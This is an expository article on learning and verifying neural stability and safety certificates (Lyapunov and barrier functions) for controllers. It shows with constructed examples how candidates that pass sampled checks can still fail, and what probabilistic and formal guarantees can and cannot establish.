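# Sampled Checks and Formal Proofs of Stability for Learned Controllers

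## What a stability certificate claims and how one is learned

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it, such as a torque for a motor or a steering angle for a car. In many recent systems the rule is a neural network that engineers trained rather than derived by hand. Such controllers often do very well in trials. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough for autonomous driving, robotics and power systems, because trials cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible situations.

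Control theory has long used certificates to establish stability or safety for a whole region of states at once. A certificate is a function of the machine's state that must satisfy certain inequalities, which imply stability or safety if they hold throughout the region. Researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates too. Learned certificates have the same problem as learned controllers, because training uses finitely many states and the inequalities must hold at every state in the region.

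### The closed loop and the Lyapunov conditions

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment. For a pendulum, it holds an angle and an angular velocity. Once a controller picks the command from the state, the state alone determines what happens next. The system and controller together form the closed loop, written as dx/dt = f(x) in continuous time or x_next = F(x) in discrete time. An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop remains, so f(x) = 0 in continuous time or F(x) = x in discrete time. Authors usually shift the coordinates to place the equilibrium at zero.

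*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) uses the standard definition of stability. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also converge to it. The lowest point of a frictionless pendulum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a pendulum released near that point swings forever. Friction makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable.

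Both definitions concern whole trajectories over unlimited time, and for most nonlinear systems nobody can write a formula for the trajectories. A Lyapunov function V avoids the need for one. V is a kind of generalised energy that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory.

| Condition | Continuous time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at the equilibrium | V(0) = 0 | V(0) = 0 |
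| Positive elsewhere | V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0 | V(x) > 0 for x ≠ 0 |
| Decrease condition | ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0 | V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0 |

By the chain rule, the product ∇V(x)·f(x) equals dV/dt, the rate at which V changes as the state moves. Here ∇V(x) is the slope of V and f(x) is the velocity of the state.

Take dx/dt = −x with V = x². The first two conditions clearly hold, and dV/dt = 2x·(−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at zero, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For the discrete-time system x_next = x/2, V goes from x² to x²/4 in one step, so the equilibrium is again asymptotically stable. Neither calculation required solving for the trajectory. Caltech course notes describe this as converting a problem about dynamics into the algebraic problem of checking inequalities.

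If V is only required never to increase (≤ 0 in place of < 0), the theorem guarantees plain stability but not asymptotic stability, because V may stop decreasing before it reaches zero. Many authors use a stronger condition and require V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), which also guarantees a minimum rate of decay.

### From a falling V to a region of attraction

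Asymptotic stability is a local property, so an engineer also wants to know the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. For dx/dt = −x + x³, this region is the interval between −1 and 1. The state returns to zero if it starts at 0.9 but diverges to infinity if it starts at 1.1.

A trajectory can leave a box of states even if V decreases everywhere in the box except the origin, so checking the decrease condition there doesn't prove that the box is a region of attraction. For example, suppose the system is a slowly decaying rotation in the plane, dx/dt = −0.1x + y and dy/dt = −x − 0.1y, with V = x² + y². Then dV/dt = −0.2(x² + y²), so V decreases at every state except the origin in the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. But at the corner (1, 1), dx/dt = 0.9, so the state immediately leaves the square. These equations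 bring it back, but a check limited to the square can't establish that, because it doesn't cover the dynamics outside.

The repair uses a sublevel set, the states at which V is at most some number c. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave while V keeps falling, because V would have to rise above c. If the whole set lies inside the checked region, V does keep falling, so the trajectory stays in the set and must converge. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) states this as a corollary of Lyapunov's theorem. In the example, the largest such set is the disc of radius 1, which covers about 79% of the square, so the argument does not show that trajectories starting in the corners converge. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states the theorem more loosely, with the entire domain as the region of attraction,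 which holds only if trajectories cannot leave the domain.

In discrete time, the system can leave the checked region in one step without landing on its boundary. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore surround the region with a shell wide enough to contain every state outside the region that the system can reach from it in one step. They then compute c*, the smallest value of V on the shell. If V is below c* at a state in the region, the next state cannot be in the shell, because V would have to rise and the decrease condition rules that out.

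Li and colleagues combine the conditions into one statement about every state in a box. Either V is at least a chosen level ρ, in which case the claim does not cover that state, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. This is weaker than requiring V to decrease over the whole box, which often fails even when a valid certificate exists.

Convergence does not guarantee safety. As Chang and colleagues point out, a system can stray far before it returns to a stable equilibrium, and it may hit a wall on the way. For safety, the counterpart of V is a barrier function h. By the usual convention, h is at least zero at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and wherever h = 0 the motion must not carry it below zero. This last condition is often strengthened to dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0, for some positive α, so h may decrease, but the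 allowed rate shrinks to zero as h does. In discrete time, the next value h(F(x)) must stay above a bound that is never negative. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². The starting states fill a disc of radius 3/5 about the origin, the unsafe states fill a disc of radius 1 about the point (2, 2), and the unit circle separates them. The remaining step is to show that h increases along the motion at every point on that circle. As with V, a condition on individual states replaces a condition on every possible trajectory, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*.

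### From hand-made functions to neural networks

Lyapunov's theorem gives no method for finding V. For most of the theorem's history of more than a century, engineers built these functions by hand, often as energies suggested by the physics, a practice that Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes as bespoke. Stable linear systems are easier because a quadratic V always exists and standard software finds it. For polynomial systems, researchers later turned to sum-of-squares programs, which search for a polynomial V such that both V and −dV/dt are sums of squares of other polynomials. A sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere, so the method covers a continuum of states without sampling. However, it requires polynomial dynamics, scales badly with the number of state variables, and becomes nonconvex if one searches for a controller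 at the same time. Dawson and colleagues trace neural candidates to a 1994 proposal by Prokhorov and a 2008 demonstration by Noroozi and coworkers on systems with two and three state variables. The current line of work began around 2018 with Richards and colleagues, who learned the region of attraction of a simulated pendulum. They objected to quadratic functions because their sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and real regions of attraction mostly are not. Chang and colleagues then trained the certificate and the controller together.

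Neural networks are a very flexible family of functions, but they lack the algebraic structure of sums of squares, which guaranteed that the inequalities held everywhere.

### Training at sampled states

The search for a certificate is an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one set for each state. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, cannot handle that directly. Researchers therefore make two changes, which Dawson and colleagues set out in general form: penalties replace the constraints, and a finite random sample of states x₁, …, x_N replaces the region. For a Lyapunov function, Chang and colleagues minimise the quantity

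L = (1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²

over the weights of the network. A sampled state where V is positive and falling adds nothing to the sum. A state where V rises at rate 0.3 adds 0.3/N, and the next gradient step changes the weights so as to push that rate down. If the controller is trainable as well, the same gradient adjusts it. No human has to label anything, because the inequalities themselves supply the error signal. As for scale, Dawson and colleagues trained a pendulum certificate with two hidden layers of 64 units on 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a box, and a barrier function for a satellite on 100,000.

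Every true Lyapunov function makes L zero, but a function with L = 0 may not be a Lyapunov function. This is partly because L is checked only on samples, and partly because the function that equals zero everywhere has L = 0 on any sample yet certifies nothing. The second problem is one reason for adding a margin. Ledesma Martin and Pauli penalise max(0, V(F(x)) − V(x) + δ). When δ is positive, the penalty at a state is zero only if V drops by at least δ there. They also add a term that discourages functions that are flat near the origin.

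Another remedy is to build some of the conditions into the network. Richards and colleagues set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), the squared length of the output of a network φ in which each layer maps only the zero vector to zero. V is therefore positive away from the origin for any choice of weights, and only the decrease condition has to be learned.

If training ends with a loss of exactly zero, margins included, then every term of the sum is zero and the inequalities hold at the samples x₁, …, x_N. The sum has no terms for other states, so V could change between the samples, within what the network can represent, without changing the loss. Dawson and colleagues therefore treat zero loss as statistical evidence that the certificate is valid, not as a guarantee.

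### Numerically valid and formally proven

A proposed certificate is a candidate until someone proves its inequalities. A candidate is *numerically valid* if the inequalities hold at every state tested during or after training. It is *formally proven* if a sound method, meaning one that never accepts a false statement, has shown that they hold at every state of the region. One such method is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. Many projects alternate between testing and proving. Abate describes a learner that fits the function at a finite set of points and a verifier that must then extend the result to the whole domain.

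Cao and colleagues distinguish strictly between the two labels. Their language model proposes a formula for the certificate, and a quick screening rejects any candidate that violates a condition at a sampled state. They write that passing the screening "provides no guarantee". A candidate counts as verified only when a solver or a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof) has established all of its conditions.

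The decrease condition is a claim about every state in a region, so one counterexample, a state where V fails to fall, refutes it. Anyone can confirm the refutation by putting that state into the formula. A pass at one state shows only that the condition holds there. Even after a million passes, infinitely many states in the region remain unchecked, so no finite number of passes proves the condition without a further argument that covers the states between those tested.

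A refutation also has limited scope, since it rules out V but the controller may still be stable. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives a two-dimensional example: dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y. For V = x² + y², the rate dV/dt is +10 at the state (3, 2), so this V is not a valid certificate for the whole plane. A simulation from that state would look alarming at first, because x climbs from 3 to about 4.1, but every trajectory of the system converges to the origin. The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves this, and its rate of change at (3, 2) is −6.2. The failed V still certifies the disc of radius 1 around the origin, because it decreases everywhere in that disc except at the origin.

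A longer search among polynomials would not have proved the claim about the whole plane either, because this system has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives another example, a cubic system in the plane with the same combination of properties. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of instability. When a search over a fixed set of basis functions fails, Dawson and colleagues conclude only that the set was unsuitable. A false certificate leaves the controller's safety unproved, and the engineer can try another V, a smaller region or a different controller.

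## How a candidate passes every sample and still fails

A controller can be stable even when its certificate is false. It is more dangerous when a candidate passes every test but the controller does not stabilise the system. Three ReLU units are enough to build an example of this. A ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns the larger of its input and zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

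### A spike between the grid points

Take a single state variable x between −1 and 1, and let the controller set its velocity directly, so dx/dt = u(x). The rule u(x) = −x sends every state to zero, and V = x² proves it. Now suppose that training leaves a narrow spike in the network's output:

u(x) = −x + 0.705·hat(x), with

hat(x) = 1000[ReLU(x − 0.604) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.605) + ReLU(x − 0.606)].

The function hat is zero up to 0.604, rises linearly to 1 at 0.605, and falls back to zero at 0.606. It stays at zero after that because the slopes 1000, −2000 and 1000 sum to zero.

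An engineer tests V on a grid of 201 states spaced 0.01 apart. The spike lies between two neighboring grid states, 0.60 and 0.61, so at every grid state u(x) = −x and dV/dt = −2x², which is negative except at the origin. The training loss of Chang and colleagues is exactly zero on this grid with or without the spike, so gradient descent gets no signal to remove it.

At x = 0.605, however, u = −0.605 + 0.705 = 0.100, and dV/dt = 2 × 0.605 × 0.100 = +0.121. The violation extends to the points on each side of the peak where u(x) = 0. On the rising side, 705(x − 0.604) = x gives x = 425.82/704 ≈ 0.604858. On the falling side, 705(0.606 − x) = x gives x = 427.23/706 ≈ 0.605142. V rises between these two states, an interval of length 0.000284, or about 0.014% of the domain. The chance that 1,000 independent uniform samples all miss it is (1 − 0.000142)^1000, or 87%. For a 95% chance of at least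 one hit, the engineer needs about 21,000 samples.

The two end points are unintended equilibria. At 0.604858 the velocity changes from negative to positive as x increases, so nearby states move away. At 0.605142 it changes from positive to negative, so nearby states move in. A state that starts at 0.8 moves towards zero until it reaches the spike, and stays at 0.605142. All other states that start above 0.604858 also end up there, and together they make up 20% of the domain. No other choice of V could make the claim true, because the controller does not bring these states to zero.

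A grid with spacing 0.0002 would catch this spike. But the construction works against any finite set of test states, because a spike can always fit in a gap between two of them. A narrower spike must be steeper. The slope of u already reaches 706 in magnitude, and a spike one tenth as wide would need a slope of about 7,050. An engineer who can bound the slope can therefore rule out such spikes, but the samples alone do not provide that bound.

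Many bad candidates are easier to catch than this one. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-trained certificates violated a condition on at least one random sample in every case study.

### A simulation that steps over the trap

The trap holds a fifth of all starting states, but whether a few simulated trajectories reveal it depends on the time step. The simplest simulation, Euler's method, computes x_next = x + Δt·u(x). Outside the spike, this multiplies x by 1 − Δt. With Δt = 0.01 and a start at 0.8, the simulated state is 0.6099 after 27 steps and 0.6038 after 28. That step skips the whole spike, and the state continues to zero.

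A trajectory that starts at 1 reaches 0.6050 after 50 steps, inside the violating region. There u is about 0.096, so the next state is 0.60596, near the outer edge of the spike. The following step leads to 0.6002, and this trajectory also ends at zero. It escapes because u has slope −706 around the false equilibrium, so each Euler step multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − 706Δt. At Δt = 0.01 the factor is −6.06, and the simulated state moves away from the false equilibrium. The false equilibrium attracts simulated states only if Δt is below 2/706, about 0.0028. With Δt = 0.001, the simulation from 0.8 stops at 0.6051, as the continuous-time system does.

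Solvers with adaptive step sizes can fail in the same way. They take longer steps where the velocities they have evaluated vary smoothly, and those evaluations may all fall outside the spike.

The coarse simulation exactly reproduces the sequence of states of a system whose digital controller recomputes u every 0.01 time units and holds it constant in between. That system would escape the trap. However, the certificate concerns the closed loop in continuous time, for which the simulation is wrong.

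### Near the equilibrium

The area near the equilibrium deserves extra scrutiny because V and its rate of change both shrink to zero there. With V = x² and dV/dt = −2x², dV/dt is only 0.000002 below zero at x = 0.001, so a very small error in the controller can make it positive. Suppose the network outputs u(x) = −x + 0.001. Then dV/dt = 2x(0.001 − x), which is positive for every x between 0 and 0.001, and the state settles at 0.001 instead of zero. The grid with spacing 0.01 again misses the failure because it has no points between 0 and 0.001.

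Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, regard some violations near the origin as unavoidable because their network for V need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, so they leave a small sublevel set around it out of the check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also leave out a small neighbourhood. They note that, under suitable conditions, the rest of the check can show that the state ends up near the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it.

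Rounding is a separate problem. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that V and dV/dt are so small near the origin that numerical artifacts can give them the wrong sign. Suppose a program computes V in single precision as g(x) − g(0), where g is a network with g(0) = 1. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If the true V is x², then at x = 0.0001 it equals 10⁻⁸, and the computed value will be either zero or wrong by a factor of ten or more. A test at that state can reject a valid candidate or accept a false one.

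Formal tools also have trouble near the equilibrium. According to *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026), both sides of the inequality vanish at the equilibrium, so states arbitrarily close to it can show up as potential counterexamples. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses an algebraic bound based on the leading terms of the dynamics for a small ball around the origin, and a numerical solver for the shell outside it.

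### At the edge of the sublevel set

Engineers usually want the largest sublevel set they can certify, so they raise the level c until a check fails. This pushes the edge of the set up to the states where V stops decreasing, and the first violations appear in a thin region along that edge.

For example, the system dx/dt = −x + x³ returns to zero only if it starts between −1 and 1. With V = x², dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative only when x is nonzero and its size is below 1. An engineer who sets c at 1.002 claims that all states up to about 1.001 in size return to zero. The states between 1 and 1.001 in size, where V does not decrease, violate the condition. They make up 0.1% of the claimed set, and 1,000 uniform samples all miss them 37% of the time. A state that starts at 1.001 diverges to infinity. In several dimensions, a growing sublevel set typically first touches the violating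 region at a single state, so the overlap is at first small in every direction.

Sampling can also lead the engineer to choose c too large. The sublevel set has to fit inside the checked region, so c must be below the smallest value of V on the region's boundary. If the engineer estimates this minimum from sampled boundary states, the estimate is either exact or too high. If V dips below c between two samples, the sublevel set extends past the boundary there, and a trajectory may leave the checked region. For this reason, *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* includes a condition on the boundary of the box among the inequalities that the solver must prove.

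### At kinks

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and its slope jumps at the kinks where two pieces meet. These kinks have no volume, so a uniform random sample lands on one with probability zero.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two state variables, where dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂, and the command u can take any value. The safe states form a disc of radius 3. The candidate barrier function is b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with four ReLUs computes exactly. It is non-negative on a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. The diamond lies well inside the disc, so it remains to check whether some controller can keep the state in the diamond.

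At any state where b has a slope, some command u seems able to stop b from falling, because u always affects b and can be as large as necessary. Near the top corner (0, 1), this requires u below about −5 at a state slightly to the right and above about +5 at a state slightly to the left. At the corner itself, no command works because dx₂/dt = 5 whatever u is.

The single corner matters because the commands just described push the state towards the line x₁ = 0 from both sides. The trajectory then moves along the kink, where no random sample will ever land, and climbs out of the diamond. Trajectories that start away from the corner can fail too. Anywhere in the diamond with x₂ above 1/5, dx₂/dt is positive, so x₂ keeps growing until the state leaves. Below −1/5, x₂ keeps falling until the state leaves. These two regions make up 64% of the diamond, and no controller can keep a state that starts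 in them inside it. A state that starts with x₂ above 0.6 must also leave the safe disc, because x₁ is at most 3 in the disc and cannot stop x₂ from growing.

Zhang and colleagues fix the check by adding conditions for the states where pieces meet. A follow-up method, *SEEV* (2024), solves separate optimisation problems for the flat pieces and for the hinges between them.

### In many dimensions

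Volume becomes a poor guide to distance as the number of state variables grows. Shrinking a 10-dimensional box evenly to a millionth of its volume leaves its sides about a quarter of their original length, because 0.25 to the tenth power is about 0.000001.

| State variables | Side of a cube with a millionth of the box's volume, as a fraction of the box's side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.001 |
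| 3 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.5 |

If the states that violate the stability conditions fill about one millionth of the sampled region, 1,000 uniform samples will miss all of them 99.9% of the time, whatever shape they form. Grids don't solve this problem because they grow too quickly with the number of variables. With a spacing of 0.01 on [−1, 1], a grid needs 201 states for one variable and about 10²³ for ten.

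Adding dimensions also makes the spike harder to find by sampling. If we add nine variables that decay as dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ and let V be the sum of all ten squares, V rises only where the spike's push outweighs the decay of the other variables, that is, where x₂² + … + x₁₀² < x₁·u(x₁). All nine must be fairly close to zero at once, so this region fills only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the box, more than a hundred million times less than before. A trillion uniform samples would miss it 58% of the time. But x₁ does not depend on the other variables, so the false equilibrium still attracts every state that starts with x₁ above 0.604858, which is 20% of starting states.

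Uniform samples may also mostly test states that the certificate does not cover. When Li and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, their certificate covered a region of attraction that took up less than 1% of the final training box.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied a related task, which is to reconstruct the set of states a system can reach at time T from a sample of simulated end states. They point out that an estimate can miss very little probability and still be far off in distance, because the missing part may be thin and remote. They then ask how many samples it takes to locate the set to within a distance r. Part of the answer depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics, an upper limit on how fast the velocity can change per unit of distance. For systems with n state variables and an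 initial set of the same volume as a ball of radius R, they prove that no method using N independent samples can guarantee this accuracy with confidence 1 − δ on every system in their class if

N < (e^(nLT)·Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹·rⁿ)) · log(1/(2δ)).

With LT = 1, R = 20r and 95% confidence, the bound is about 850 samples for two state variables and 2.5 × 10¹⁴ for ten. The bound is this large even though the class excludes initial sets with thin spikes, which would make the task even harder.

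### Searching with gradients

One can search for a violation instead of waiting for a random sample to hit one. The search tries to maximise dV/dt, or V(F(x)) − V(x) in discrete time. It starts at random states, computes the gradient of this quantity at each, and moves each state a short way along the gradient. If a step leaves the allowed region, the search moves the state back to the nearest point in the region. This method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is also used to find the small changes to an image that fool a classifier. Ledesma Martin and Pauli run it every ten training epochs and add the violations it finds to the training data.

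A violation often matters only inside a particular sublevel set, so Li and colleagues maximise the smallest of three numbers: dV/dt, V − c′ and c − V. All three are positive only if V is rising and the state lies in the band between a small level c′ near the origin and the outer level c.

Whether the search finds the spike depends on where it starts and how far it moves at each step. Outside the spike, dV/dt = −2x², which increases towards the origin. A search that starts to the left of the spike therefore ends at x = 0, where dV/dt is also 0, without finding a counterexample. A search that starts to the right, in about 20% of the domain, moves towards the spike. Starting from 0.8 in steps of 0.01, it visits only grid states (0.79, 0.78 and so on) and passes over the violation between 0.61 and 0.60. In steps of 0.0001, it finds the violation at 0.6051 after 1,949 steps. With steps that small,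 searching from 20 random starts finds the violation about 99% of the time.

In one dimension, gradient search has no advantage, since the same number of random samples would almost certainly find a counterexample too. In the ten-dimensional version, the gradient moves the nine extra variables towards zero while it moves x₁ to the spike, so a fifth of random starts still reach a counterexample within about 10,000 steps. Random sampling needs more than a trillion evaluations for an even chance of finding one. This is why researchers who train certificates rely on gradient search.

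A search by projected gradient descent (PGD) follows local slopes, so finding nothing shows only that no path from its starting points led to a violation. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested how well counterexamples can be hidden from this search. They used small classifiers that take between 10 and 75 numbers as input, and the property to check was that the class stays the same throughout a small box around a given input. For each of 26 networks, they chose ten boxes and tried to plant one misclassified input in each box. One part of the training loss trained the network to be wrong at the planted input, but only by a slight margin, because large errors are easier to find. The other part trained it to be right at every input that PGD found.

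They then attacked each box with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a collection of several attack methods. Of the 260 planted inputs, 206 were counterexamples that no attack found. In two of the networks, the researchers also measured the average distance from the planted inputs to the nearest correctly classified ones, which was 0.00026 and 0.00073 in boxes that extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a version of the benchmark among its tests. Every instance there has a counterexample, so if a verifier reports one as proved, the verifier very likely has a bug.

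These networks are not controllers, and their makers hid the counterexamples on purpose, but researchers who learn certificates also commonly train against whatever PGD finds. This training removes the violations that PGD can find but may leave others. If PGD finds no violations after training, that is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than the same result from a method that wasn't used in training.

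Choosing samples adaptively does not remove the problem of dimension either. In Liu and colleagues' reachability experiments with a simulated robot arm, adaptive selection of starting states improved accuracy for a given number of samples, but accuracy still fell as the dimension grew. This result is only empirical, because their theoretical lower bound covers only independent samples.

### Whether tiny violations are harmless

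One could reasonably object that a trajectory crosses a region 0.0003 wide in an instant, so V can hardly increase before it falls again. Random samples can also bound the volume of the violating region with high confidence, although Wang and colleagues caution that probabilistic bounds need not cover the worst case. If a small enough volume implied stability, sampling would be enough. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) derives non-probabilistic global results from such bounds.

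Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, proved a precise version of the objection. Let dx/dt = f(x) have n state variables, and let V be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Both f and the slope of V must be locally Lipschitz, so neither can change infinitely fast. Choose two levels 0 < c₁ < c₂, and let D be the band of states where V lies between them, which must be closed and bounded. For some rate a > 0, let the bad set Ω contain the states of D at which V does not fall at that rate, meaning dV/dt ≥ −aV. V may even rise at some of them. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

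- The vector field does not vanish in D: f(x) ≠ 0 at every state of the band.
- The largest value of dV/dt in D, written b, is smaller than a·c₁.

There are then positive constants ε̄, g and h such that, if every connected piece of Ω has volume at most some ε below ε̄, a trajectory that starts in D with V below c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε never reaches the level c₂. After a finite time, V also stays at or below c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε. The volume limit applies to each piece separately, so Ω may have many pieces.

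The proof compares volumes to bound how far a trajectory can travel during a period in which V falls more slowly than at the rate ηa, where η is a little less than 1. Since dV/dt cannot change abruptly, every state of D within some fixed distance γ of this stretch of the trajectory also belongs to the bad set. A disc of radius γ that moves with the state, at right angles to the motion, therefore sweeps out a tube that lies entirely inside one piece of Ω. As long as the tube does not overlap itself, its volume is the size of the disc times the distance travelled. The piece has volume at most ε, so the distance is at most ε divided by the size of the disc.

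The proof requires f(x) ≠ 0 because a short distance implies a short time only if the state keeps moving. On a closed and bounded band, a speed that is never zero has a positive minimum, so the limit on distance also limits the time. The minimum speed also limits how sharply the path can bend, which prevents a short tube from overlapping itself. V can therefore increase only a little during the crossing. If the period begins and ends inside the band, V is falling at the rate ηa at both ends, and for small enough ε it decreases overall during the crossing. Repeated crossings then bring V down exponentially to the lower level.

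The spike satisfies every assumption except a positive minimum speed. With V = x², a = 1.9, and the band between c₁ = 0.25 and c₂ = 1, the largest value of dV/dt is 0.121, well below a·c₁ = 0.475, and both u and the slope of V are Lipschitz. But u is zero at 0.604858 and 0.605142, so the minimum speed is zero and there is no limit on the time a trajectory can spend in the bad set. A trajectory starting from 0.8 enters the bad set and stays there, so V never falls below 0.366.

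In one dimension, dV/dt can change sign away from the origin only where u passes through zero, because the slope of x² is nonzero there. With two or more state variables, dV/dt can also change sign where the velocity is nonzero but at right angles to the gradient of V. Liu and colleagues use this in an example where states in the plane spiral towards the origin, except that a disc of radius 0.01 around the point (0.8, 0) disturbs the motion, and V = x₁² + x₂² rises at its centre. The disc has area 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the theorem's limit of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴. (The paper prints the larger of its two limits, 3.95 × 10⁻⁴, but its definition calls for the smaller.) Trajectories that cross the disc are slightly delayed but still converge.

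A harmful bad set can be about as small as a harmless one. That disc covers about 0.02% of the band in which the theorem applies. A spike one tenth as wide as the original would have a bad set of about the same relative size, and it would still stop trajectories from a fifth of all starting states. Extra dimensions do not guarantee an escape, since the ten-dimensional spike also has a false equilibrium.

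To apply the theorem, an engineer must know the minimum speed, the largest value of dV/dt and the Lipschitz constants over the whole band, and samples alone do not establish these either. The 2014 version of the theorem does not assume that f is non-zero, but it limits the volume so strictly that its authors could not construct an example in which V rises anywhere and the theorem still applies. The 2018 paper also proves a global version that yields convergence to the origin itself. In that version, the permitted volume shrinks to zero as the band approaches the origin, so even this theorem allows little violation close to the equilibrium.

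Noise gives the objection some further support. The stable false equilibrium is only 0.00028 from the unstable one, so a sudden jolt of that size towards the origin would free the state. But a steady push would have to be stronger than 0.1, about a sixth of the speed the controller would normally command there.

### A single gap in a barrier condition

When a barrier function violates its condition, there may be nothing to make up for the violation, because the basic condition allows trajectories to run along the edge of the set with no margin. A Lyapunov function that rises briefly can fall again in the rest of the region, and the almost-Lyapunov theorem depends on that extra decrease.

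In one example, a state circles the origin once every 2π time units. The unsafe states are those at a distance greater than 1, the starting states lie between 0.5 and 0.9, and the barrier function is h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². In a sector 0.001 radians wide, the state moves outwards at speed 0.5. Everywhere else, its distance from the origin stays constant, so dh/dt = 0 and the barrier condition holds on the circle where h = 0. The sector covers 0.016% of that circle, so 1,000 random samples of the circle miss it 85% of the time.

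Every trajectory passes through this sector once per revolution and comes out 0.0005 further from the origin. The basic condition does not require any inward motion elsewhere to offset this drift. Without it, a state that starts at distance 0.9 becomes unsafe after 200 revolutions, and one that starts at 0.5 becomes unsafe after 1,000. A test that follows the first state for 100 revolutions ends at distance 0.95, and every state it checks is safe.

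## What random samples can guarantee

In the barrier example, 1,000 random samples usually miss the narrow sector, but 50,000 miss it only about once in 2,900 attempts. With enough samples, an engineer can therefore reliably claim that violations are improbable, even among untested states, but cannot rule them out.

### A candidate fixed in advance

Suppose training is over, so the candidate V no longer changes. The engineer now draws N states independently from some distribution, for example uniformly from the region. Let p be the probability that a single draw lands in the violating region. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). The chance of a clean result is then at most β if

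N ≥ ln(1/β)/ε.

An engineer who draws at least N = ln(1/β)/ε random states and finds no violation can say with confidence 1 − β that the violating region has probability at most ε. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/β) is about 13.8, so N is about 138,000.

Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles N, whereas lowering ε by a factor of ten multiplies N by ten. The formula does not depend on V, the controller, or the number of state variables, because the argument uses only whether each draw passes or fails.

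The confidence refers to the random draw of samples. Among candidates whose violating regions have probability above ε, the test wrongly accepts at most a fraction β in the long run. This does not mean that an accepted candidate is valid with probability 1 − β.

### A certificate fitted to the samples

This calculation fails if the engineer trained V on the same states, because training selects V to pass at those states. The engineer can test V on fresh samples instead. Another option is the scenario approach, which uses the same samples for fitting and for the guarantee, and corrects the guarantee for the fitting.

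Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, set it out as an optimisation problem. Let d be the list of v parameters in the certificate, and let h(x, d) be positive wherever the certificate violates its inequality at state x. Ideally, one would find the d and the smallest number μ such that h(x, d) ≤ μ at every state of the region. The scenario version imposes this only at N independently drawn states, the scenarios. Call its solution d* and μ*. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that if h is convex in d for every fixed x, and if

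Σᵢ₌₀ᵛ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

then with confidence at least 1 − β, a new state has h(x, d*) > μ* with probability at most ε. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. If μ* is zero or negative, the same bound covers violations of the certificate's inequality itself. With only the term i = 0, the condition would be the one for a fixed candidate, so the other terms are the price of fitting. A simpler condition, which is also sufficient, is N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + v + 1).

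Convexity means that the value of h at the average of two parameter lists is never larger than the average of its values at the two lists. The certificate V = d₁x₁² + d₂x₁x₂ + d₃x₂² meets this requirement when the controller is fixed, because V and its rate of change are then linear in d₁, d₂ and d₃. If the engineer also searches for the controller, the unknowns multiply one another and h is usually no longer convex.

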